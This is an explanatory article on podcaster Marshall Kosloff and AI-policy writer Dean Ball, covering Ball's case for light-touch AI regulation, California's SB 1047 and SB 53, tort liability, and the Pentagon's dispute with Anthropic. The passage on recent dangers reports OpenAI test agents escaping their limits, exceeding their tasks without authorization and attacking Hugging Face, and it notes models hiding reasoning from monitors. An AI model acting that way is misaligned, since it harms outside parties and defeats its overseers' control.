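# Marshall Kosloff, Dean Ball and the right-of-center case for light-touch AI regulation

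## The podcast, its host and Dean Ball

Marshall Kosloff is an American podcaster who hosts The Realignment, an interview show about the changing ideas and coalitions of American politics. Dean Ball is a writer on AI policy who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 and joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2026. For a time, both had ties to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank that works on technology policy. Only Ball has a worked-out position on AI. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him as very skeptical of most proposals for governing AI, but also as taking seriously the possibility that AI will upend society.

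Ball's position is called light-touch regulation, which means governing AI mainly through existing law, disclosure and narrow rules, without licenses or prior approval. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Much of the existing law that would apply to them is tort liability, under which injured people can sue those who wrongfully harmed them for compensation. The dispute also involves federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, because American states have begun to write their own AI laws.

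### From Hudson to Niskanen

In political science, a realignment is a lasting change in which groups of voters support which party. Kosloff and his original co-host, Saagar Enjeti, use the word more loosely. In their standing description of The Realignment, they describe the country as going through "shifting views on national security, economics, technology, and the role of government."

The podcast covered technology from its first episode. Kosloff and Enjeti were then media fellows at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and their first guest was J.D. Vance, then an investor and the author of *Hillbilly Elegy*. According to the Hudson Institute, Vance came on to discuss the future of conservatism, the backlash against Big Tech, industrial policy and the rise of China. He returned with the writer Michael Lind for the live taping that opened the second season.

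FAI's name was in the show notes by October 2023. That December, it flew The Realignment to the Reagan National Defense Forum, where Kosloff interviewed defense-technology executives, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. In September 2024, Kosloff moderated several panels at FAI's Reboot conference and released two of them as episodes of the podcast. The last episode under FAI's name, an interview with the former Texas land commissioner George P. Bush, dates from March 10, 2025. The notes for several episodes from the spring of 2024 also link to the podcast of another technology interest, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with no indication of whether the firm paid for the link.

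On September 11, 2025, Kosloff opened a new season of The Realignment by announcing that the show had moved to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank. His guest was Steve Teles, a political scientist and Niskanen senior fellow who had already been on the show many times. By then the two had spent more than a year promoting the "abundance agenda", a program for building more housing, energy and infrastructure by clearing bottlenecks and making government more capable. An October 2024 episode is titled "Why We Embraced the Abundance Agenda."

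### Ball's career

Ball went into government from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia. CSIS's *The State and Local AI Regulation Landscape with Dean Ball* (2025), a podcast dated March 19, identifies him as a research fellow in Mercatus's Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project and a former senior program manager at the Hoover Institution. At the time he also had a secondary affiliation with FAI, a nonresident fellowship, which another podcast, From the New World, listed after Mercatus when it interviewed him in early 2025. While holding both positions, he wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI.

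In April 2025 Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. He left in August, before he and Rozenshtein discussed his time in the administration on August 14 in *Navigating AI Policy* (Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* gives his stay as four months, and Wiblin gives it as five. Wiblin calls him the main staff writer of the Action Plan, the administration's program for federal AI policy.

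FAI, where Ball was a senior fellow, became his main base only after that. A later Hoover Institution biography also lists him as a policy fellow at Fathom, a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation and a visiting lecturer at Yale Law School. In June 2026, he announced in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was leaving FAI to build a new team at OpenAI that would shape the company's policy on frontier AI.

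Ball's changes of job affect how to read him and are a reason to date every quotation, though they don't make his arguments right or wrong. When he criticized California's AI bill in 2024, he was a researcher at an academic center with no government role. He drafted the Action Plan for an administration, so its text may not always reflect his own opinions. Since June 2026, he has been an employee of a company that frontier-AI rules would bind.

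### No known episode with Ball

Kosloff and Ball share a think tank and have overlapping interests, but no episode of The Realignment with Ball as a guest is known. There is none among the episodes from October 26, 2023 to January 30, 2024, or among those from February 27, 2024 to June 3, 2026.

That is well over 150 numbered episodes, but not all of them. The count leaves out episodes 451 to 456, from February 2024, and everything before late October 2023 or after June 3, 2026. It is also based on titles and show notes, and a few episodes have no notes beyond links. Kosloff also moderates conference panels, not all of which appear in the podcast feed. Kosloff and Ball may therefore have had a conversation, but there is currently no basis for saying that Ball told Kosloff anything, or for crediting Kosloff with questions that drew out Ball's views.

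The gap is most surprising in the summer of 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to set safety duties for developers of very large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. From May to early October, The Realignment covered the presidential race at length, along with cryptocurrency policy, tech billionaires and a good deal of military history, but SB 1047 does not appear in any of the show notes.

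Ball discussed the bill on other people's podcasts that summer. One of them, The Dynamist, is easy to mistake for Kosloff's, but it is FAI's own show and its host was Evan Swarztrauber. He interviewed Ball and Brian Chau, the head of a group opposed to the bill, in *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball*. After the veto, he had Ball back with the FAI economist Sam Hammond for *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond*. Ball also appeared twice on the podcast of Lawfare, a law and national-security site. Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the bill on July 5, while it was still before the legislature, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto on October 4 in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

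The confusion is understandable, because on July 30, 2024 Kosloff released a crossover episode with FAI's podcast, The Dynamist. In the episode, *J.D. Vance and the Future of the Right*, Swarztrauber interviewed Kosloff and two other guests: Oren Cass, the founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, and Jon Askonas, a professor of politics at Catholic University and FAI senior fellow. The questions included whether Vance would continue the Biden administration's actions against Google, Amazon and Apple, and how he might influence AI policy. Ball was not on the episode, which is the closest the feed comes to Kosloff discussing AI policy with people from FAI.

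### Technology as a question of coalitions

Kosloff's own views on technology are harder to determine than Ball's. In his notes he mostly names the subjects of a conversation and leaves the positions to his guests, and he is willing to give each side of a dispute an hour. On April 2, 2024, Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal privacy oversight board, argued on The Realignment for forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. Two days later Taylor Lorenz, then a *Washington Post* columnist, and Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued against the House bill that would have required the sale. A listener could hear both episodes without learning what Kosloff wanted Congress to do.

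When he covers technology, he is fairly consistently interested in who is allied with whom. At the Reboot conference in September 2024, he asked the *New York Times* reporter Teddy Schleifer and the analyst Samo Burja how far Silicon Valley had moved to the right, and whether Democrats could win back the industry's center. They also discussed how much the "techlash", the public and political turn against the big technology companies, had changed the valley's politics.

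The fullest example is Kosloff's 66-minute interview with Askonas on The Realignment, released on February 4, 2025, two weeks into Trump's second term. They discussed how the "Tech Right", the founders and investors who had swung behind Trump, fitted with the rest of his supporters. The episode notes list four groups in the coalition: MAGA populists, the "Make America Healthy Again" movement (MAHA), the Tech Right and older-style conservatives. That week's news was a test case, as the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, was taking apart USAID, the foreign-aid agency. But the reading Kosloff attached was two articles on technology and the family, and the episode's title puts smartphones and pornography ahead of the budget fight.

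This bears on AI even though AI is not among the listed topics. Rules about children's phones and online pornography constrain technology companies, so a coalition that wants such rules will not necessarily want light ones for AI. The Tech Right and the family-policy conservatives can vote for the same president and still disagree about whether the state should restrain a new technology before or after it does damage. It is unclear how much of this picture is Kosloff's. Askonas was on the show to explain the factions, and he also covered similar subjects with Ball as one of the first guests on AI Summer, the podcast that Ball co-founded while at Mercatus (Understanding AI, *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era*). The safest reading is that Kosloff chose the framing and Askonas supplied the details.

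When The Realignment covers AI itself, the subject is usually warfare, the economy or energy demand. In December 2023, John Brennan of Scale AI discussed AI's role in national security. In January 2026, the author George Dougherty argued that robotics and AI were changing warfare as much as mechanization had a century earlier, and the Niskanen scholar Brink Lindsey ended a conversation about capitalism's legitimacy by discussing the challenges and opportunities of AI. In May 2026, Kosloff and Representative Josh Harder debated energy demand in the AI era. Neither liability for AI developers nor federal preemption of state AI laws appears in the notes for these episodes.

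Kosloff does argue for his own views, and has done so more as the show has gone on. After about 350 episodes, he released a short statement announcing "Part II" of The Realignment, saying it was time to stop merely describing realignments and set out what should be done. By 2026 he was arguing for a center-left project. "The Missing Liberal Story", an essay he wrote for the States Forum Journal and read on the podcast that February, holds that liberalism's most urgent task is to find a story about the country that voters recognize. In the April season finale, the writer Danielle Lee Tomson interviewed him about the essay, and they argued for a fusion of the left and liberals. FAI once funded the podcast, but that does not make Kosloff a spokesman for the conservative case on AI today.

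The States Forum also gave him a new interest in state government. Its co-founder Daniel Squadron, a former New York legislator, came on the podcast in August 2025 to argue that much of the real power in American politics, and the best chance to test new ideas, lies in the states. Michael Laskawy, who edits the journal, returned to the theme on March 10, 2026, in a 51-minute episode on why Americans increasingly look to their states for solutions. Both men were making a general case about liberalism and federalism, and AI does not appear in the notes for either interview or for the essay. Kosloff's hopes for the states may lead him to dislike a federal law that cancelled their AI statutes, but nothing in these notes shows him applying the idea to AI.

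## The case for regulating AI late and lightly

Ball made his fullest case for waiting in his interview with Wiblin on 80,000 Hours, recorded on September 24, 2025. He argued that nobody yet knows what kind of business frontier AI will be or how the technology will develop. The companies might sell a commodity, as utilities do, or dominate their market, as Standard Oil did. His technical example was continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills after training. Engineers might achieve it by brute force, keeping a huge amount of text available to the model while it works, and the rules needed would hardly change. Or they might build a model that rewrites its own parameters as it runs. That would bring different risks, so a law written for one approach would fit the other badly.

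Ball expects early mistakes to stick, because "regulation invites path dependency." He applies this to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. In public he mostly defended open source as good for innovation, but his deeper reason was that it could limit a company's power. If one AI company came to be worth $50 trillion, the ability of many others to build rival systems would be a check on it, and a law aimed at dangerous uses might remove that check. He also allowed that open source might turn out to be terrible, but his argument depends only on nobody being able to tell yet. In a written summary, Wiblin adds that early rules could target the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power.

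They could also create the wrong institution. Ball thinks every group whose jobs AI threatens, including teachers' unions, actors and therapists, would press a central AI regulator for protection. He pointed to laws in Illinois and Nevada that reserve mental health services for humans. He is open to protecting some human jobs, but wants legislators to do it deliberately, not through an agency meant for catastrophic risks. The two laws are only partial evidence for his prediction, because they show that professions can win protection from a legislature, not that they could take over a safety regulator.

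Ball argued that to stop anyone anywhere from training a dangerous system, governments would have to treat computing power like uranium, licensing buyers and monitoring all large data centers. By June 2026 he had a more immediate example in an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models in the 30 days before release, with most details classified and intelligence agencies largely in charge. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the public would lose sight of the most advanced AI, and that a small group of busy officials would make worse decisions than a society debating openly.

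This case does not assume that AI will be weak or safe. Ball saw an 80 or 90 percent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI robustly better than people at all cognitive work, within 20 years. He thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself, partly because it will take decades to connect AI to enough physical machinery. But he called catastrophic misuse "a real threat model, obviously," and mocked the idea that victims of an engineered pandemic could simply sue the terrorist. He also fears an economy in which AI does most of the thinking and most people have lost their bargaining power.

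He wants to wait partly because he expects such a large change. If advanced AI is going to transform government, he sees little point in stretching today's aging agencies to cover it. He also thinks that being 60 or 70 percent sure of his picture of the future is enough to bet his own money on it, but not enough to impose it on everyone else by law.

### What Ball would do now

Ball does accept early action against a well-defined threat. His main example is post-quantum cryptography. Experts have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so it makes sense to set standards for a replacement before such machines exist. He thinks biosecurity and cybersecurity are fairly close to this case.

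Elsewhere he looks for measures that would be useful under almost any forecast. One is transparency. Publishing how they measure and limit risks informs the public and makes companies think harder, because a court may later read the document. He would also have them publish how they intend a model to behave and how often it behaves that way. He supports protection for whistleblowers, research into the inner workings of models, and identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing power, like those banks run on customers.

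He wants layers of defense against biological weapons. Developers would monitor how people use their models, and companies that make DNA to order would screen the sequences. He would add surveillance for new pathogens, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, because a customer could evade screening that starts at 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them. He expects companies and scientists to do most of this work, with liability, insurance and some law supplying the incentives. But he conceded to Wiblin that government is best placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes, which markets and insurers may not handle efficiently.

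### Replies to waiting

Wiblin's main objection was that lawmakers who wait for a clear view of AI may act too late. New rules need people and institutions to carry them out, and a government that starts early can correct its mistakes year by year. AI is also likely to keep changing too quickly for anyone to get a clear view. Ball answered that democratic government is meant to be reactive, which defends the legitimacy of waiting but doesn't address whether government can act fast enough.

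The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the harms are plain, changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended keeping decisions reversible. This supports Ball's worry about lock-in, but it applies equally to the decision to let a technology spread unchecked.

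Ball and Wiblin came closer to agreeing about rogue AI. Ball had said that taking the threat seriously implied global governance and mass surveillance. Wiblin asked him to suppose a 10 percent risk, and listed milder responses: research on how models work, transparency, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of them were worth doing. How to handle a threat that these measures can't contain remains in dispute.

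The critics' best point is that some harms are irreversible. Legislatures can amend a bad law, and Ball himself complains that Colorado keeps wanting to delay its AI act, but nobody can undo a pandemic. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year misaligned AI would leave his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, found this hard to reconcile with Christiano's seat on the board. The figure is one man's judgment, and he was not responding to Ball. Still, anyone who thinks the risk is even a fraction of that can't wait for the public to react first. Ball can reply that a government's sole control of frontier AI might be just as hard to undo.

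Competition is another problem for light-touch regulation, because it may lead companies to abandon voluntary precautions. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Ball in June 2026 that he objected above all to the race toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. Ball, who had not yet started at OpenAI or seen its plans, described people in the labs as unsure whether they had a plan and whether they would follow it. He favored a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to treat narrow safety agreements between companies as a cartel. Such a letter would permit restraint, but a company could still choose to keep racing.

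### The split on the right

These disagreements run through Trump's coalition. Ball, who describes himself as an old-school classical liberal, belongs with the libertarians who fear state power most. The Tech Right, which includes the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, wants America to build quickly. The populists, whose best-known voices include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, distrust the companies. Ball attended the National Conservatism Conference in 2025 and confirmed press reports of strong feeling against AI there. He considers Trump very pro-AI, but thought the president might turn against AI if his base did, for example over lost jobs.

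Ball and his FAI colleague Sam Hammond had each argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe would be more at home on the right than on the left. In Ball's account, Democrats build policy from the demands of many interest groups and defer to universities, which still doubt that AI will be transformative, while Republicans are quicker to believe that Silicon Valley is making something powerful and terrible. He expected populists to take up calls to pause or stop AI rather than the technical transparency bills he prefers. This is a Republican's view of Democrats, and events have complicated it. *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026) notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and the French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon called for a pause that September.

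Libertarians and populists both worry about concentrated power but disagree about whether companies or the state are the greater danger. Early in 2026 the Pentagon moved against an AI company, which forced both groups to take a position. Most of Trump's MAGA supporters applauded the move, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*, while Ball publicly opposed it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

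The company was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an EconTalk interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Ball told the economist Russ Roberts how the dispute began. In 2024 the Defense Department agreed to use Claude on classified systems under two main limits, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill targets without human involvement. The Trump administration kept both limits when it expanded the contract in the summer of 2025. That fall a newly confirmed under secretary, Emil Michael, demanded the right to "all lawful use." Anthropic gave up many of its other restrictions but kept those two.

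On March 4, 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk, a step that Rosen (2026) called unprecedented against an American company. Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to bar all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball called this an attempt at "corporate murder," since Anthropic gets its chips and cloud computing from companies that also supply the military. The formal order was narrower and barred contractors only from using Claude in their work for the department. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the order illegal but unlikely to be very disruptive. Ball was more worried and asked what would have become of Microsoft if the Pentagon had treated Windows this way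 in the early 1990s.

Ball conceded that companies probably shouldn't set military policy by contract. A manufacturer may say that its jet is not certified above a certain altitude, but telling the military not to fly it there is a policy decision. But the department could have canceled the contract or written a procurement rule against such terms. Instead it used a power meant for companies under the control of foreign adversaries. Ball considered this an attack on private property, because companies would have to sell on the government's terms or face ruin.

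The objection follows from his case against early regulation. He had warned that interest groups would use a safety regulator for their own ends, and here officials used a security power against a company they saw as a political enemy. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, went further and suggested repealing the power, despite its usefulness against the Chinese company Huawei.

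The government replies that the military can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product during an operation, or whose terms might reach it through other contractors. Roberts put it to Ball that the department is responsible for keeping Americans safe, and that a private company shouldn't dictate what it may do. Takshashila's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) points out that Anthropic had helped to make the government's case by arguing that frontier AI was powerful enough to need controls like those on nuclear weapons. Officials could answer that something so powerful should not be left to a private firm. Ball responded that governmental control is not the same as democratic control, which is fair, though Anthropic's executives weren't elected either.

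Anthropic sued the government and alleged that officials were calling its customers and urging them to drop the company. In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that a federal appeals court in Washington had heard Anthropic's challenge in May. He thought that the administration expected to win and that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court by the summer of 2027.

Ball wants more legal limits on government surveillance. Agencies can already legally buy location data from phone apps, and the main limit on its use was the time analysts needed to study it. AI removes that limit, so he agreed with Anthropic that existing law was not enough. He would regulate private developers lightly but restrict the state much more tightly. He wrote this at FAI, about three months before joining OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic that had reached its own agreement with the department. In June he still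 said he would have resigned from the White House over the designation.

### When the time has come

Ball has changed his mind in response to evidence before. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, convinced him that much stronger systems were close, which is partly why he came to support California's transparency law, SB 53. He told Wiblin that such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, without any change to their basic design.

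The dangers have since become more concrete. In June 2026 Ball said that cyber and biological risks were "clearly not fake anymore." In July, OpenAI test agents escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Weeks later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no one was prepared for what was coming, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns AI Is Beating Humans at Key Tasks* (2026). In October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

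In 2025 Ball thought that someone would probably have to create a rogue AI on purpose. In August 2026 he wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post on OpenAI's site, that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorized. He added that people were right to worry about superintelligent AI outside human control. He still ranked concentrated power as the largest long-run risk and wanted any collective action to be as narrow as possible.

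His position has changed most on preparation. He and other employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to. He told Berruezo that such a power could become "a hugely tyrannical power grab" if badly designed. In the same interview, he called for laws against AI systems owning property, though that problem has barely begun.

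By the standard of Ball's own example, post-quantum cryptography, AI-driven cyberattacks now seem well enough defined for government to act on. Self-improving AI is less clear, but in June Ball said that even a 10 or 20 percent chance of a sudden leap was reason to plan now and set triggers in advance. He was talking about the labs, though the same reasoning applies to governments. Without a plan, officials have to improvise, as they did that month when the administration imposed export controls with about 90 minutes' notice and took Anthropic's new Fable model off the market. Ball thought they had basically panicked and found their reasons afterward. In November, he predicted in *The Silent Consensus* that much AI policy would be made amid overlapping emergencies. If so, lawmakers who wait until a danger is obvious will probably have to write their rules in a hurry.

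Ball's employer, OpenAI, has a stake in the timing. A call for governments to develop a brake puts little burden on the company until one exists. His posts on its site carry a notice that the views are his own, and in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* he said that his employer would not direct his writing. One of his suggestions would burden OpenAI. The newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He told Berruezo that developers should perhaps slow advances in intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers work on the problem.

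## California's SB 1047 and the use of liability

Ball's best-known fight over regulation was about SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), relied on a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was therefore not covered, whatever it cost. Anyone who gave a covered model at least 3 × 10^25 operations of further training, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency would update the computation figures every year, while the dollar figures would rise only with inflation.

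Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for catastrophic risks. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm," keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the precaution a sensible person or company would take. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

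SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

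The bill gave the attorney general the power to enforce these duties and left victims whatever right to sue they already had under other laws. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum civil penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, those maximums were $15 million and $45 million. These sums are small compared with the losses from a catastrophe, but the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders.

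### Amendments and veto

The bill had been stricter earlier in the year. In April, the version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024) would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. In August, State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, dropped this agency, called the Frontier Model Division, and kept only a board to approve the updated thresholds and other rules. He also removed criminal penalties for perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer before any harm or imminent threat.

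Governor Newsom vetoed the bill despite these changes. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he didn't rule out a California-only law.

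### Ball's objections and the replies

Ball shared Newsom's dislike of the compute threshold. In 2024 he argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. In 2025 he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan made a more technical version of the complaint in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which first appeared in September 2024, the month of the veto. These models do better when they have more time to think about a question, but a training threshold doesn't count the computing power they use to think. The small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at math and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

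The computation used in training was also getting harder to measure. A developer might use one model to generate data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the extra computation counted. If two states decided differently, one could regulate a model that the other did not. Developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to investigate how developers calculated their totals.

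The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not object to rough proxies in general, since the law often uses them. They also accepted that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably pass any threshold set in 2025. But they worried that many less advanced models would pass it too. SB 1047's $100 million floor would have helped with that problem, but it would also have excluded dangerous models that were cheap to train.

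Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the bill was pretty modest. The final text partly supports that description for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, although critics had feared that the requirement would extend to copies on strangers' computers. A company that spent heavily on retraining someone else's model would take on duties of its own.

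The bill would still have made it riskier to release a model's weights, because a developer would have had to consider what others could do by modifying its model, including removing the safeguards. In his main paper on liability, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argued that open-weight developers would in practice have to pay for harm however careful they were, because a company that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions. This probably goes too far, since a court deciding what was reasonable could also consider what the public would lose if the developer kept the weights private. But nobody knows how a court would treat that loss, and a developer can't take the weights back if it guesses wrong.

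Ball also complained about legal uncertainty. The bill required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols, but none of these factors would settle a case. Supporters can reply that the uncertainty exists without the bill. Ball thinks some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to frontier developers already, so the veto left courts to define reasonable care with even less guidance.

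### Why Ball supported SB 53

The release of o1 had already made Ball more willing to accept a law, and Wiener's next bill imposed much lighter requirements than SB 1047. SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) highlighted the law's whistleblower protections and its channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

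SB 53 has no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Legislators also removed a requirement for annual independent audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The remaining provisions were close to the transparency that Ball already favored. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which should make a bad rule a little less likely to last.

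SB 53's weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. A company can face a penalty for falling short of what it promises, so one that promises little may comply easily. The law therefore depends on customers, journalists and legislators reading what companies publish.

SB 53 still uses the 10^26 threshold, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That July, Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law might combine a model threshold with rules about the whole company, as "a sensible, intermediate step" toward the approach they preferred.

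### Regulating companies instead of models

They wanted the law to apply to a company because of its size or spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. If a company spent $1.2 billion on a dozen small models that work together, each trained with no more than 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would not have covered any of the models, but a spending trigger would cover the company and everything it does.

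Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one at a time.

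They also considered regulating uses, which is closer to what Newsom seemed to want and what Ball had earlier seemed to want, and found that it could be worse. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Its wording was so broad that a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write one. And if a model learned during training to deceive people, its users would have little chance of noticing.

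A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since courts already look through such arrangements in banking and labor law. The two writers have more trouble with dangerous models from smaller companies. If many firms could build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, a rule for billion-dollar developers would not cover most of them. They admit they have no very good answer, beyond making society more resilient and still watching the companies at the frontier. They also leave open what those companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

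### Negligence, strict liability and very large harms

Liability is a separate dispute about who pays after something goes wrong. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm even if it was careful. SB 1047's duties followed the negligence model. Either rule gives a developer a financial reason to prevent accidents, as long as it can afford to pay for them.

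A hypothetical developer worth $5 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. A $200 million safety program would remove the risk. Society would gain from the program, because it prevents an expected loss of $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the program. Strict liability would not change this, because a court still couldn't collect more than $5 billion.

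Gabriel Weil, a law professor, offered a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). He would apply strict liability to harms from advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident, to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. In the example, the company could not pay $95 billion of the possible damage, and a 1 percent chance of that damage has an expected cost of $950 million. Suppose the model also has a 50 percent chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court would award $1.9 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the company's expected costs rise by $950 million and the safety program is clearly worth buying.

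Weil's approach makes companies pay for risks that would otherwise fall on everyone else, without requiring the government to know in advance which precautions are best. But it works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate the odds of a disaster that hasn't happened. In the example, an award based on an estimate three times too high would bankrupt the company.

### Ball's doubts about the courts

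Ball would keep some liability for AI. If a model escaped from a developer's tests and started defrauding people, he thinks the developer could and likely should have to pay. He objects to making developers pay when a customer misuses a model to hurt someone. Victims of a telephone scam can't sue the phone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes that people commit with computers. Courts usually ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball thinks almost any harm is foreseeable when a company sells something as general as intelligence.

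Ball also has practical complaints. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. If someone were harmed by Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic, he expects Anthropic would be the easiest target, regardless of who was most at fault. Most cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they set no precedent for later courts, and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. Above all, the first real standards for frontier AI might come from judges and juries with no particular knowledge of it, in whichever cases reached them. With China competing hard, Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by more than a month.

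Ball's comparison with telephones and electricity is weaker than it looks. He acknowledges that many industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so their protection came with obligations. An AI developer that runs its own model can also watch for dangerous requests and refuse them, which an electricity company can't do. The comparison fits open-weight developers better, because they usually can't see how people use their models.

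### Private governance and SB 813

Ball proposes instead that AI developers receive legal protection in exchange for oversight. Under this system of private governance, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one and would then have to pass its annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency, and competition among them to keep their rules from becoming needlessly complicated.

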